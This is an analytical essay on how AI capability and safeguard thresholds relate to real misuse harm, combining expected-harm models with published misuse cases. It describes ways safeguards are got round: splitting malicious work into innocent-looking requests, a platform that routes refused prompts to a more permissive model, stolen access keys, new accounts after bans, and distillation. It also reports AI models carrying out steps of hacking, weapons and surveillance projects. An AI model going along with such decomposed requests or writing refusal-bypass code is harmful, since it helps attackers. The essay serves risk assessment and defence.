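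This estimate is probably too low now. By May 2026, two models could almost always complete AISI's longest cyber tasks, of up to 12 hours. These are different tasks, and AISI doesn't time them by the fastest team, but such models probably belong in the 40% to 65% range. The estimates also stop at the hardest puzzle, so an AI that can do far more gets the same figure as one that barely solves it.

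### From one step to nine attacks

The larger project estimates every number in the formula for nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states, at three levels of AI: no AI help, the best AI available in October 2025, and an AI that can solve every task in two benchmarks. A simulation repeatedly draws random values from the ranges each expert gave and multiplies them to get a distribution of expected harm.

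Turning a score into one of these levels takes some improvisation. BountyBench, the other benchmark, consists of real software flaws. The best system that Murray and colleagues knew of had found five of the 47, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The risk model's input is the hardest task the AI can do, which is unclear from these results. Murray and colleagues added the five ranks to get 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to find those 14 flaws and nothing harder.

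The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur fraud scenario. An AI that solved both benchmarks raised it further. In some scenarios the AI mainly adds attackers, and in others it mainly makes attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Two pairs of scenarios test whether AI lets attackers hit larger targets, which is the main way it could make each attack more severe. For ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the estimated number of groups attacking small companies rises, but the number attacking large ones barely increases. For attacks on electricity networks, the estimated number of attackers grows faster for large utilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grows faster for small ones. These estimates only weakly support the idea that a higher capability threshold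 means more severe attacks as well as more of them.

All of these results should be heavily discounted, because the nine human experts worked on only one of the scenarios, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. On the shared scenario, the simulated specialists' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower.

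These gaps compound when a formula multiplies the estimates. If the estimates of actors, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the correct value, or about 37 times too small. The human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the best AI of the time appeared to reduce expected harm. The simulated specialists argued that it would hinder attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did. Narrower ranges lower the average when the baseline includes a small chance of a very large value, so the reduction may have little to do with how AI affects attackers.

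### Amounts and ratios

Even without AI, the baseline is uncertain. Murray and colleagues estimate that about 10 groups carry out the kind of ransomware attack in the shared scenario. They start with roughly 700 affiliates, the crews that attack with ransomware supplied by larger gangs, and assume that about 200 are groups of around ten people. They then keep only the 40% that attack companies of the right size, the 40% of those that both lock and steal data, and the 29% of those that get in through software flaws, which leaves nine or ten groups.

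Each step is reasonable, but slightly different assumptions give anything from 1 group to 40. The estimate of attempts per group is 200 a year, with a range from 75 to 500. Multiplying the low ends gives 75 attempts a year, and the high ends give 20,000. Both extremes are unlikely, but they differ by a factor of 267. By comparison, the whole effect of AI on the malware step in the pilot was an increase from 25% to 58%, a factor of 2.3.

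Someone comparing two AI models can avoid much of this problem by dividing one result by the other. If the number of groups is the same in both cases, it cancels out, and so does any error in it. In the example with 10 groups, an AI that raises the malware step to 0.5 doubles the harm whether there are 10 groups or 40. A risk model can therefore be fairly informative about which AI is more dangerous even if it is almost useless for estimating the damage in dollars. Murray and colleagues similarly recommend using their figures to set priorities but advise against basing decisions on the exact values. However, the ratio becomes unreliable if the AI brings in new attackers, because the number of groups then differs between the two cases.

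An average is also a poor measure of severity. If 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $900 million, the average is about $10 million, the same as if every attack cost $10 million. That difference matters greatly to a company that wants to prevent catastrophes. The project's experts estimated averages and how uncertain they were about them, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that extreme losses need a separate model.

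Attacks that don't happen yet are even harder to estimate. If no amateurs currently attack nuclear facilities, the baseline has zero actors and zero attempts, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The estimates also leave out better defences, which could reduce the harm from the same AI.

### Putting safeguards into the formula

Both projects assume that attackers can already use all of the AI's capabilities. They estimate what a capability threshold implies and leave out the safeguard threshold. The later report does so because determined people can still jailbreak even leading models. It suggests that a future version could multiply the harm by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

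That factor has to apply to the added harm rather than the total. Suppose that AI raises the malware step from 0.25 to 0.5, but only 20% of groups can get past the safeguards. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.2 gives 0.1, which would mean that releasing the AI makes criminals less successful than before. In fact, the other 80% would carry on with their old success rate, so the correct figure is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3

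The expected harm is then $18 million a year. The AI adds $3 million with safeguards and would have added $15 million without them.

The remaining problem is converting hours of red-team effort into a figure like 20%. Clymer and colleagues propose an uplift model that does this by expressing everything in terms of time. It is the most direct attempt so far to turn a safeguard threshold into expected harm.

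Experts first draw a time-cost curve, p(t), which gives the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time t on the project. They then estimate the distribution of novices' willingness to pay, f(t), which shows how much time people who attempt this kind of harm are prepared to spend. With a attempts a year and an average damage D per success, the expected harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral multiplies the chance of success at each possible project length by the share of people who would spend that long, then adds up the results.

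The developer calculates R with no AI assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one. The assistant's uplift is the harm with the protected assistant minus the harm that would exist anyway. (In the paper, the equation for the existing harm contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which seems to be a misprint.)

Safeguards stretch the time-cost curve. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day, and E(r) the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Then

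p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

A novice who has received r answers has made as much progress as someone using the unprotected assistant, but has spent E(r) more time. The red team supplies E(r) by recording how many requests each member gets answered over time. A figure such as AISI's seven hours is only one point on the E(r) curve.

### Ten minutes and seven hours in a project of weeks

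A made-up case shows what AISI's two timings might mean. Suppose that a harmful project takes a novice 320 hours without an AI assistant and 200 hours with an unprotected one. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. People make 20 attempts a year, and each success does $50 million of damage. The time they are willing to spend is spread evenly between 80 and 480 hours.

| | Total time | Share willing to finish | Expected harm per year | Added by the assistant |
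|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 320 hours | 40.0% | $40.0 million | |
| No safeguards | 200 hours | 70.0% | $70.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Jailbreak takes 10 minutes | 200 hours 10 minutes | 70.0% | $70.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Jailbreak takes 7 hours | 207 hours | 68.3% | $68.3 million | $28.3 million |
| Jailbreak takes 7 hours and costs five bans | 287 hours | 48.3% | $48.3 million | $8.3 million |

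The safeguards that take about forty times as long to break prevent only about 6% of the added harm, because someone prepared to spend five weeks on a project will rarely give up over one more day.

The result changes a lot if the novice is slower than AISI's expert. The assistant saves 120 hours in this example, so a novice who needs more than 120 hours to bypass the safeguards saves no time by using it. That is about 17 times the expert's seven hours, which doesn't seem implausible for a novice who has to invent a new attack. But a published attack would remove most of that delay.

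Expected harm also depends on how long a jailbreak keeps working. In the example safety case, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. Suppose the novice needs the assistant on 25 separate days and has to find a new jailbreak each time. If each jailbreak takes seven hours to find, the total is 175 hours and the assistant is no longer worth using. If each takes ten minutes, the total is just over four hours and the assistant still adds $29 million of expected harm. The difference between AISI's two systems therefore has little effect if one jailbreak lasts for the whole project, but it determines whether the assistant is worth using if a jailbreak lasts only a day.

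The last row of the table assumes that each ban costs 16 hours, because the provider checks customers' identities and a new account is hard to get. In general, bans matter more than the search itself when

number of bans × hours lost per ban > hours spent searching

If the search takes seven hours, a single ban that causes a delay of a full working day is enough. Longer searches also tend to lead to more bans, because they produce more failed attempts that the provider can notice. But bans achieve little if a replacement account takes minutes to buy, and nothing against someone who runs a downloaded model. Clymer and colleagues would also ask experts to adjust the measured delay for illegal ways of getting an account, which the testers can't try.

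The result also depends on which other AI models are available. If novices can already use an equally capable model without safeguards, they can finish in 200 hours anyway. The harm is then $70 million with or without the new assistant, so the uplift is zero whatever the assistant's safeguard threshold. Uplift is therefore a fair measure of what one release changes, but a low uplift can look reassuring even when the total harm is high.

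This model uses the same D for every success, so severity never varies. It also fixes the number of attempts, so it can't account for people who are deterred before they start, or for new people who try because they have heard that an assistant can help. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model" and acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they argue that developers can choose values that err on the side of overestimating risk.

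One clear advantage of time as a measure is that it shows how quickly a developer must react. Clymer and colleagues used example values to simulate the release of a universal jailbreak partway through a deployment. The risk rose gradually because novices needed a long time to finish even with full access, and it took three months to cross the developer's limit. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would have acted in time. This reasoning fails for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

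### How much weight expert judgement can bear

The main objection to these models is that most of their inputs are educated guesses. Nobody has measured how a Cybench score changes a criminal group's success rate, or how many hours a would-be attacker will spend before giving up. Multiplying guesses doesn't make them more reliable, so a result such as $28.3 million looks far more exact than it is.

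Some of the experts' answers add to the doubt. In the human part of the larger project, one expert gave an estimate with AI that was three times lower than the baseline without it. Another gave the same estimate for every task on a benchmark, regardless of difficulty. For some of the nine experts, there was almost no correlation between how far their answers were from everyone else's and how uncertain they were, although presumably the outliers should be less certain (the correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8).

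The laboratory trial of biology novices was a rare chance to check such judgements against results. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted a success rate for participants with AI that was about five times the actual rate, although the trial was too small to rule out the uplift they had expected.

Murray and colleagues reply that trials with real participants are expensive, and that nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers. Trials also measure only existing AI, while experts can estimate the effect of a future model that scores higher. The nuclear industry has long used expert estimates for similar reasons. When people publish specific numbers, others can also see exactly where they disagree, which is much harder with a label such as "high risk".

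The reply's most convincing point is about disagreement. The pilot's experts disagreed mainly over whether hacking puzzles resemble real attacks, which a trial could investigate. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of the same kind won't help. The nuclear comparison is weaker, because nuclear engineers can check many of their estimates against long records of how often pumps and valves fail. Developers of AI risk models have hardly any such records, so their experts rarely find out whether they were right.

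The reply is also a better reason to build the models than to trust their totals. A developer could reasonably use one to find out which assumption matters most. In the made-up case above, that would be how long a jailbreak keeps working, so the company could focus on faster fixes. The developer would have a much harder time defending a promise, based on the same model, that expected harm will stay below a fixed dollar amount.

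### Biology and very rare events

Trials could supply some of the formula's inputs for biology. Zhang and colleagues argue that expertise used to be a natural barrier to dangerous experiments and that people can now get much of it from a general-purpose AI. In the formula, this would raise the number of people able to try and their chance of success at the steps that depend on knowledge. It wouldn't directly change the steps that depend on materials, equipment or practical skill.

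The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters seem to reason similarly. They linked fivefold uplift in the laboratory with only a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak, as one would expect if laboratory skill is one of several obstacles. But the forecast is a judgement about a hypothetical result and has the same problems as the other expert estimates.

Severity accounts for far more of the expected harm in biological misuse than in cybercrime. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a deliberate outbreak is 1 in 10,000 per year and that it would kill a million people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year. If AI doubles the chance, the expected harm doubles to 200 deaths a year, but the chance of seeing such an outbreak in the next ten years is only about 0.2%. A few years of good records could reveal that a ransomware forecast is wrong by a factor of two, while the same error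 in a biological forecast could go unnoticed for centuries.

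## What recorded misuse shows when set beside the test results

AI companies have published enough cases of misuse for a rough comparison with earlier test results for their models. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations involved espionage, extortion, fraud, weapons software and biology. Google's threat analysts publish a similar report about every three months, based partly on break-ins that Google staff investigated.

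Anthropic and Google choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely check them. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones it found, so readers can't tell from them how often misuse happens or what it usually looks like. Both companies also have a stake in how readers see the cases. Nearly all of Anthropic's cases end with a ban, and Google sells the kind of AI defences it recommends. But several of Anthropic's cases describe its own safeguards failing, which a company is unlikely to make up.

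### Break-ins with models that fail the full test

One of the UK AI Security Institute's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Someone who relied on this test might have expected serious break-ins to start with models like Mythos Preview. Anthropic's cases don't fit that expectation. Fable and Mythos are its strongest classes of model, and they appear in only one of its misuse cases, which was illicit distillation (using one model's answers to train another without permission). Their absence proves little, since the public can't use Mythos at all. But the people behind the cyber cases did considerable damage with the lower classes,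 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus:

| Who | What the model did | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Ran phishing campaigns and parts of break-ins, and rebuilt malware when security software caught it | Mail from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 national identity records |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Searched for stolen credentials, explored victims' systems and extracted data | More than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
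| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Looked for software flaws around the clock and scouted foreign governments | Student data from an education company, and citizen records from a government agency |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Probed websites for weaknesses and attacked them without supervision | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, for which the criminal sought $1.5–2.5 million |
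| French-speaking hacktivist working alone | Wrote attack code, managed other AI agents and built a search engine for exposing people | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |

Anthropic doesn't give the exact model version in these cases, and some of the activity dates from before Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. The comparison with the 32-step test is therefore rough, but models of about that class were good enough to help people carry out very large thefts.

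One likely reason is that a criminal can step in when the model gets stuck, while a model in the test has to take every step itself. Criminals can also skip steps. Most of the ShinyHunters affiliates' intrusions began with credentials that someone had already stolen, so the model didn't have to find its own way in.

Attackers can also afford to fail. The Russian-speaking criminal found one method that worked and tried it on about thirty AI companies in four days. If a method works on only 5% of targets, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is

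1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

A test on one simulated network doesn't measure this advantage.

An easier test gave a better warning of this misuse. In RAND's follow-up trial, the agent, which ran partly on Opus 4.6, completed every attack on undefended targets. Those attacks were closer to what many of these groups were doing, because they mostly looked for exposed passwords and unpatched systems.

Refusals seem to have done little to stop the five operations. Anthropic's investigators found and banned the accounts, in some cases after weeks of activity. In a separate case, the model refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development, and the user ended up with a program that logged keystrokes and took screenshots. A red team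 that sent only the openly malicious requests would have reported a 10% attack success rate, which is a poor guide to how the project turned out.

Bans were also less effective than they appear, because several groups used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist ran the whole campaign on stolen keys for a month, and the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic.

A cost threshold that deters attackers using their own money means little to those spending a victim's. FAR.AI's lower bound for the best-defended models was $14,000. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that thieves who broke into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI models sometimes ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and as much as $1 million in the worst cases. However, charges that large also make the theft easier to notice.

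### More automation, mostly familiar attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it suspected of working for a state. AI CERTs, an AI certification company, reports that Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the campaign's tactical steps, but adds that some researchers urge caution because independent validation is limited. The share of steps is also a questionable measure of the model's importance, since one human decision about whom to attack can matter more than many automated scans. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some of these actors used attack software that anyone can download.

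Google's reports describe a similar progression. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described attackers moving from using AI as a time-saver to deploying malware that uses AI while it runs. Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (May 2026) announced the team's first case of a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed yet.) CyberInsider reports that by September one criminal had used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours.

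Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes the most automated case so far. Its analysts found a system called exploit_agent on a server that the operator had left exposed. According to Help Net Security, the system can run without human involvement. It analyzes security updates for popular web applications, identifies the flaws they fix, then writes and launches attacks on sites that haven't installed them.

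Judging by the victims' data, the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Those attacks may have done real damage, but none that is known compares with the damage from the ShinyHunters thefts. The system drew on several models, including some that ran locally, so no single model's threshold could have predicted what it did.

Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in the Hindustan Times article *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that most attackers still go after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and at much greater scale. The automated tools also leave traces that make them easier to detect, which Google describes as trading stealth for velocity.

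The effect on the total number of attacks is harder to see. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's count of zero-day exploits, which averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026 before jumping to 22 in August. The jump covers only one month, and the figures don't show how many of the exploits AI helped to make.

Much of what AI produces for attackers also doesn't work. When the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. They were probably written by AI, and they were useless. They still did some harm, because security researchers had to check them while looking for real attacks.

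### How well the 2025 objection has aged

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco point out that benchmarks measure how reliably a model does a task, which is only one of the factors that determine how often attackers will misuse it. The others are whether AI makes attacks cheaper, lets attackers hit more targets at once, reduces the skill they need or helps them avoid detection.

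Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example was phishing. Studies had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another organisation counted a slow rise until March 2023 and then a sharp fall, which it attributed to the closure of a provider of free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails probably wasn't what limited phishing. They compare this with research on images altered to fool AI systems, which produced thousands of papers over a decade but hardly any documented attacks that caused harm.

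Their conclusion that feared abilities had not yet become practical threats was reasonable at the time but is now out of date. They had allowed for this possibility, since slow adoption could also explain the phishing figures.

Later evidence supports their explanation better than their conclusion. Anthropic attributes the change to lower costs, more simultaneous targets and less need for skill, three of the four factors they listed. The evidence on the fourth, avoiding detection, is mixed. The Russian spies' agents automatically rebuilt malware until security software no longer detected it, but the tools in Google's report are fairly easy to detect.

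The Russian operation also fits the phishing argument. Its AI agents registered web addresses, set up the servers behind them, and sent the emails. If setting up web addresses and servers was the main obstacle to phishing, a test of email writing would have missed the most important ability.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda list separate factors that affect impact: who the attackers are, whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack. The later cases show more people attacking, but little evidence of new kinds of attack. None of Anthropic's cyber cases depended on a technique new to defenders. The company argues that automation cuts an attacker's costs and leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged, so targets that weren't worth the trouble become worth attacking. By that argument, AI has mainly raised the likelihood of misuse. Elsewhere in the same report, however,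 Anthropic writes that AI has also increased the severity of criminal hacking, but it gives no measurement that would settle the question.

### Biology, where blocked research continued

Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that by February 2026 the company couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

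Anthropic has since described five cases of biological research that could serve both medicine and weapons. The people involved are working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes. The company doesn't claim that they intended harm, and none of the cases is known to have caused damage.

| Research | Model | What the safeguards did | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Not stated | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
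| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models | Data analysis, planning and editing |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Opus 5 | Allowed it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing and redesigning venoms | Not stated | Largely allowed it | Help with a database and design software |
| Redesigning toxins | Not stated | Largely allowed it | Help with design work and progress reports |

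In the first case, the safeguards worked as a red team would want. A classifier blocked every exchange about the grant application and led Anthropic's investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. But the platform's developers had built it to send any prompt that Claude would reject to a competitor's more permissive model. They tested this routing before release, and the test failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude.

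Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The virus research also progressed, and Claude edited some of the resulting documents. Claude also wrote much of the code for rerouting prompts, because the developers presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The platform's customers no longer had to get past Claude's safeguards, so a safeguard threshold for Claude measured a difficulty they no longer faced.

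The bird flu case is the best evidence that thresholds can work. Classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks working with two of its weakest, exchanging thousands of messages. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. It based this judgement partly on a detailed reading of the exchanges and partly on what it already believed about the two models, so the judgement isn't fully independent of the tests.

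In the other three cases, nobody had to break a safeguard. Anthropic built the classifiers to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons, but these users were professionals working on something else. A red team could spend hundreds of hours trying to get past such classifiers without learning anything about the requests they allow. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

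Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states gives a rough idea of how unusual such cases are. The search found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse.

### Conventional weapons, where tests followed misuse

Anthropic also describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to develop weapons or the software that controls them, and in the other two they used it to buy parts or gather intelligence. The company has no evidence that the group in Yemen deployed a working weapon, and it reports no attack with a weapon from any of the six cases.

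The group in Yemen came closest to a real-world test. It had Claude write guidance software for a rocket, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid the purpose of the work and spread it over many sessions. It then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had also built simulation software that works without Claude.

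In the development cases, the people involved already had the hardware and the expertise, and Claude took the place of software engineers. That helped with one step of the process, and much can still go wrong afterwards, as the failed launch shows.

Other requests contained even fewer signs of misuse for safeguards to detect. A Russian buyer used Claude to find suppliers of goods that could have military uses and to write emails about them, and each request looked like routine office work. Of the Russian drone developers' nine accounts, only one contained weapons work, and the rest contained only ordinary freelance jobs.

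Anthropic had already found this misuse when it developed new evaluations of weapons engineering and targeting alongside its report, so the scores came too late to forecast these cases. The evaluations show models improving steadily at such tasks and will help with later models. Anthropic also launched new classifiers for weapons requests only recently.

### What went with severity

Most of the people in Anthropic's report used the same few classes of model from the same company, yet the damage ranged from none known to the theft of millions of records. Other factors, such as an audience, a powerful client or a well-chosen victim, explain much of that range.

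The influence operations offer the clearest comparison. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce stories for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages but attracted very few real readers. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic also used Claude to write political stories, but had a radio station to broadcast them. No test of the model could have measured that station's audience. On a six-level scale of reach, Anthropic puts the agency at level two and the radio operation at level four.

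In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The case is serious because of the client's reach. The system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped further development but left it in place.

The choice of target mattered just as much in hacking. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An equally difficult break-in at a company with no customer data would have done far less harm.

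Automation was a poor predictor of severity. Anthropic writes that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", and that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. By contrast, a dating-app company had Claude play more than 4,700 fake people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. This required no jailbreak or advanced ability, so both kinds of threshold would have given little warning.

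Persistence and access to several models mainly helped users get past safeguards. The virology platform's operator came back after a ban and sent refused prompts elsewhere. A Chinese researcher building software to suppress air defences ran a local model alongside Claude.

In a separate study of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk actors. They now differ in orchestration, meaning how well they organise models and tools into a working operation. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malware or attack tools. With so many accounts doing this, it can't be much help in identifying the most dangerous ones. But "high-risk" is Anthropic's own rating, so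 the study doesn't show that orchestration predicts damage.

In biology and weapons, expertise and equipment still seem to matter a great deal. Every serious case involved people who had a laboratory, hardware or years of training.

Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker they assume before they run a test, much as medical researchers register trials in advance. The profile would cover technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The UK AI Security Institute's seven-hour result is for a very skilled person attacking one system. The virology platform's operator was a rather different attacker, with paying customers, hidden routes to several companies' models and months to work.

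A threshold is a score for a model, so it can't explain why two people do different amounts of damage with the same one. This limits how much of the variation in severity it could ever account for:

largest possible R² = variance of the models' average damage / variance of damage across all cases

Suppose 100 people misuse each of two models. With model A, 99 of them cause $10,000 of damage each and one causes $10 million. With model B, 98 cause $10,000 each and two cause $10 million each. The average damage per case is about $110,000 for A and $210,000 for B, so a test that ranks B as more dangerous is correct and useful. But the choice of model explains less than 0.2% of the variance in damage among the 200 cases.

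A threshold could therefore predict average harm well but be nearly useless for predicting how bad a particular case will be. The published cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show whether real thresholds predict even average harm.

### What stronger models and safeguards changed

We have decent evidence that better models expanded what people could do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. A year later, a single hacktivist was running a campaign against 42 targets. Anthropic believes such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

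That belief is plausible, but there is no comparison group. ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts before these cases, and nobody can say how much its affiliates would have stolen without Claude. Free attack software also spread during the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the models.

The biology cases allow a slightly better comparison. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 gave a professional researcher mainly clerical help over several weeks. Opus 5 wrote another researcher's whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. The projects were different, and neither case shows that the science would have worked, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from capability tests.

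Attackers also behave as if capability matters. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked thirty AI companies was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, and tried more than a dozen ways in without success. This persistence suggests that the criminal expected the unreleased model to be more useful than older ones.

Safeguards also influenced which models attackers chose. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities by distillation but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, explicitly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The bird flu researcher and the virology platform also ended up using models that refused less. In these cases, at least, ranking models by their safeguards would have predicted fairly well which ones people used.

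Whether strengthening one model's safeguards reduces harm depends on what the less protected models can do. For someone with access to several models, the effort required is the lowest safeguard threshold among those good enough for the task. Suppose three models are good enough, and their safeguards take 40 hours, seven hours and ten minutes to break. Raising the 40 hours to 400 makes no difference, because the person will use the ten-minute model. If only the 40-hour model is good enough, each hour added to its threshold is an extra hour of work for that person.

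The bird flu case was closer to the second situation, because the other models the researcher could use were much weaker. The virology platform may have been closer to the first, though Anthropic doesn't report how good the competitor's answers were.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could make the first situation more common. In Anthropic's research, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the answers concerned those subjects. The stronger model's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model.

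## How the prediction could be tested against real harm

Correlating each model's threshold with the harm people did with it would give a misleading result, even with perfect records, because companies act on their test results. When a model crosses a policy threshold, its developer strengthens the safeguards and restricts access, and both reduce the harm observed later.

OpenAI adds protections when it gives a model a higher capability rating, which makes the rating hard to test against real harm. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and complete tasks for a user, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. It applied the stricter protections as a precaution, without definitive proof that either model had reached that level, so a model treated as High may not have that level of ability. In September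 2026 it declared GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and limited the strongest hacking functions to a few testers. If Astra leads to little harm, the restriction may be the reason, and the designation could still have been correct.

### How safeguards can hide a valid threshold

In a hypothetical example, a company has four models and an excellent capability test. With each extra point on the test, the harm that people would do with the model under basic safeguards doubles. The company adds further protection to models that score 3 or higher.

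| Model | Capability score | Yearly harm with basic safeguards | Share that added safeguards prevent | Yearly harm observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $10 million | 0% | $10 million |
| B | 2 | $20 million | 0% | $20 million |
| C | 3 | $40 million | 50% | $20 million |
| D | 4 | $80 million | 87.5% | $10 million |

The score has a correlation of 0.96 with the harm under basic safeguards but exactly zero with the observed harm. If the added safeguards on model D prevented 95% of the harm, its observed harm would be $4 million and the correlation would be −0.29, so a good test would look slightly worse than one with no predictive value.

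An analyst could recover the doubling by comparing only A and B, which have the same safeguards. An analyst could also correct for the safeguards by dividing the observed harm by the share that gets through, which for model D gives $10 million / 0.125 = $80 million. But the result is very sensitive to errors in that share. Assuming that the safeguards stop 80% of the harm gives $50 million, and assuming 95% gives $200 million. The correction is also partly circular, because the share is one of the things a safeguard threshold is supposed to help estimate.

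Safeguard thresholds have the opposite problem. Companies tend to put the strongest safeguards on their most capable models, so strong safeguards may be correlated with more harm even where they prevent a great deal of it. In medicine, this is called confounding by indication. Patients on the strongest drugs often die sooner because doctors give those drugs to the sickest people.

### Displaced users, short records and missing cases

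Strong safeguards also move some people to other models. If they drive 50 of model X's 80 offenders to an open-weight model, the count for X falls to 30. Researchers who studied only X would conclude that the safeguards had prevented 50 cases, even if all 50 offenders continued their misuse on the other model and the total hadn't changed.

Those offenders have a growing number of models without safeguards to choose from. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that the sharing platform Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models that someone had deliberately trained to lack safeguards. By October 2026, Casper put the number at 15,000 in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), though he may have counted differently. Offenders who run a model on their own device are also harder to count, because nobody moderates what they do.

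Newer models have had less time to accumulate cases of misuse. A model with 24 cases after two years looks worse than one with six cases after three months, but the newer model has twice as many per month. Reports can also arrive years late. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews in 2025 and 2026 with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, and reports that the group had been using leading AI systems in its operations since 2023. A study that counted misuse of the 2023 models for one year would probably have missed this.

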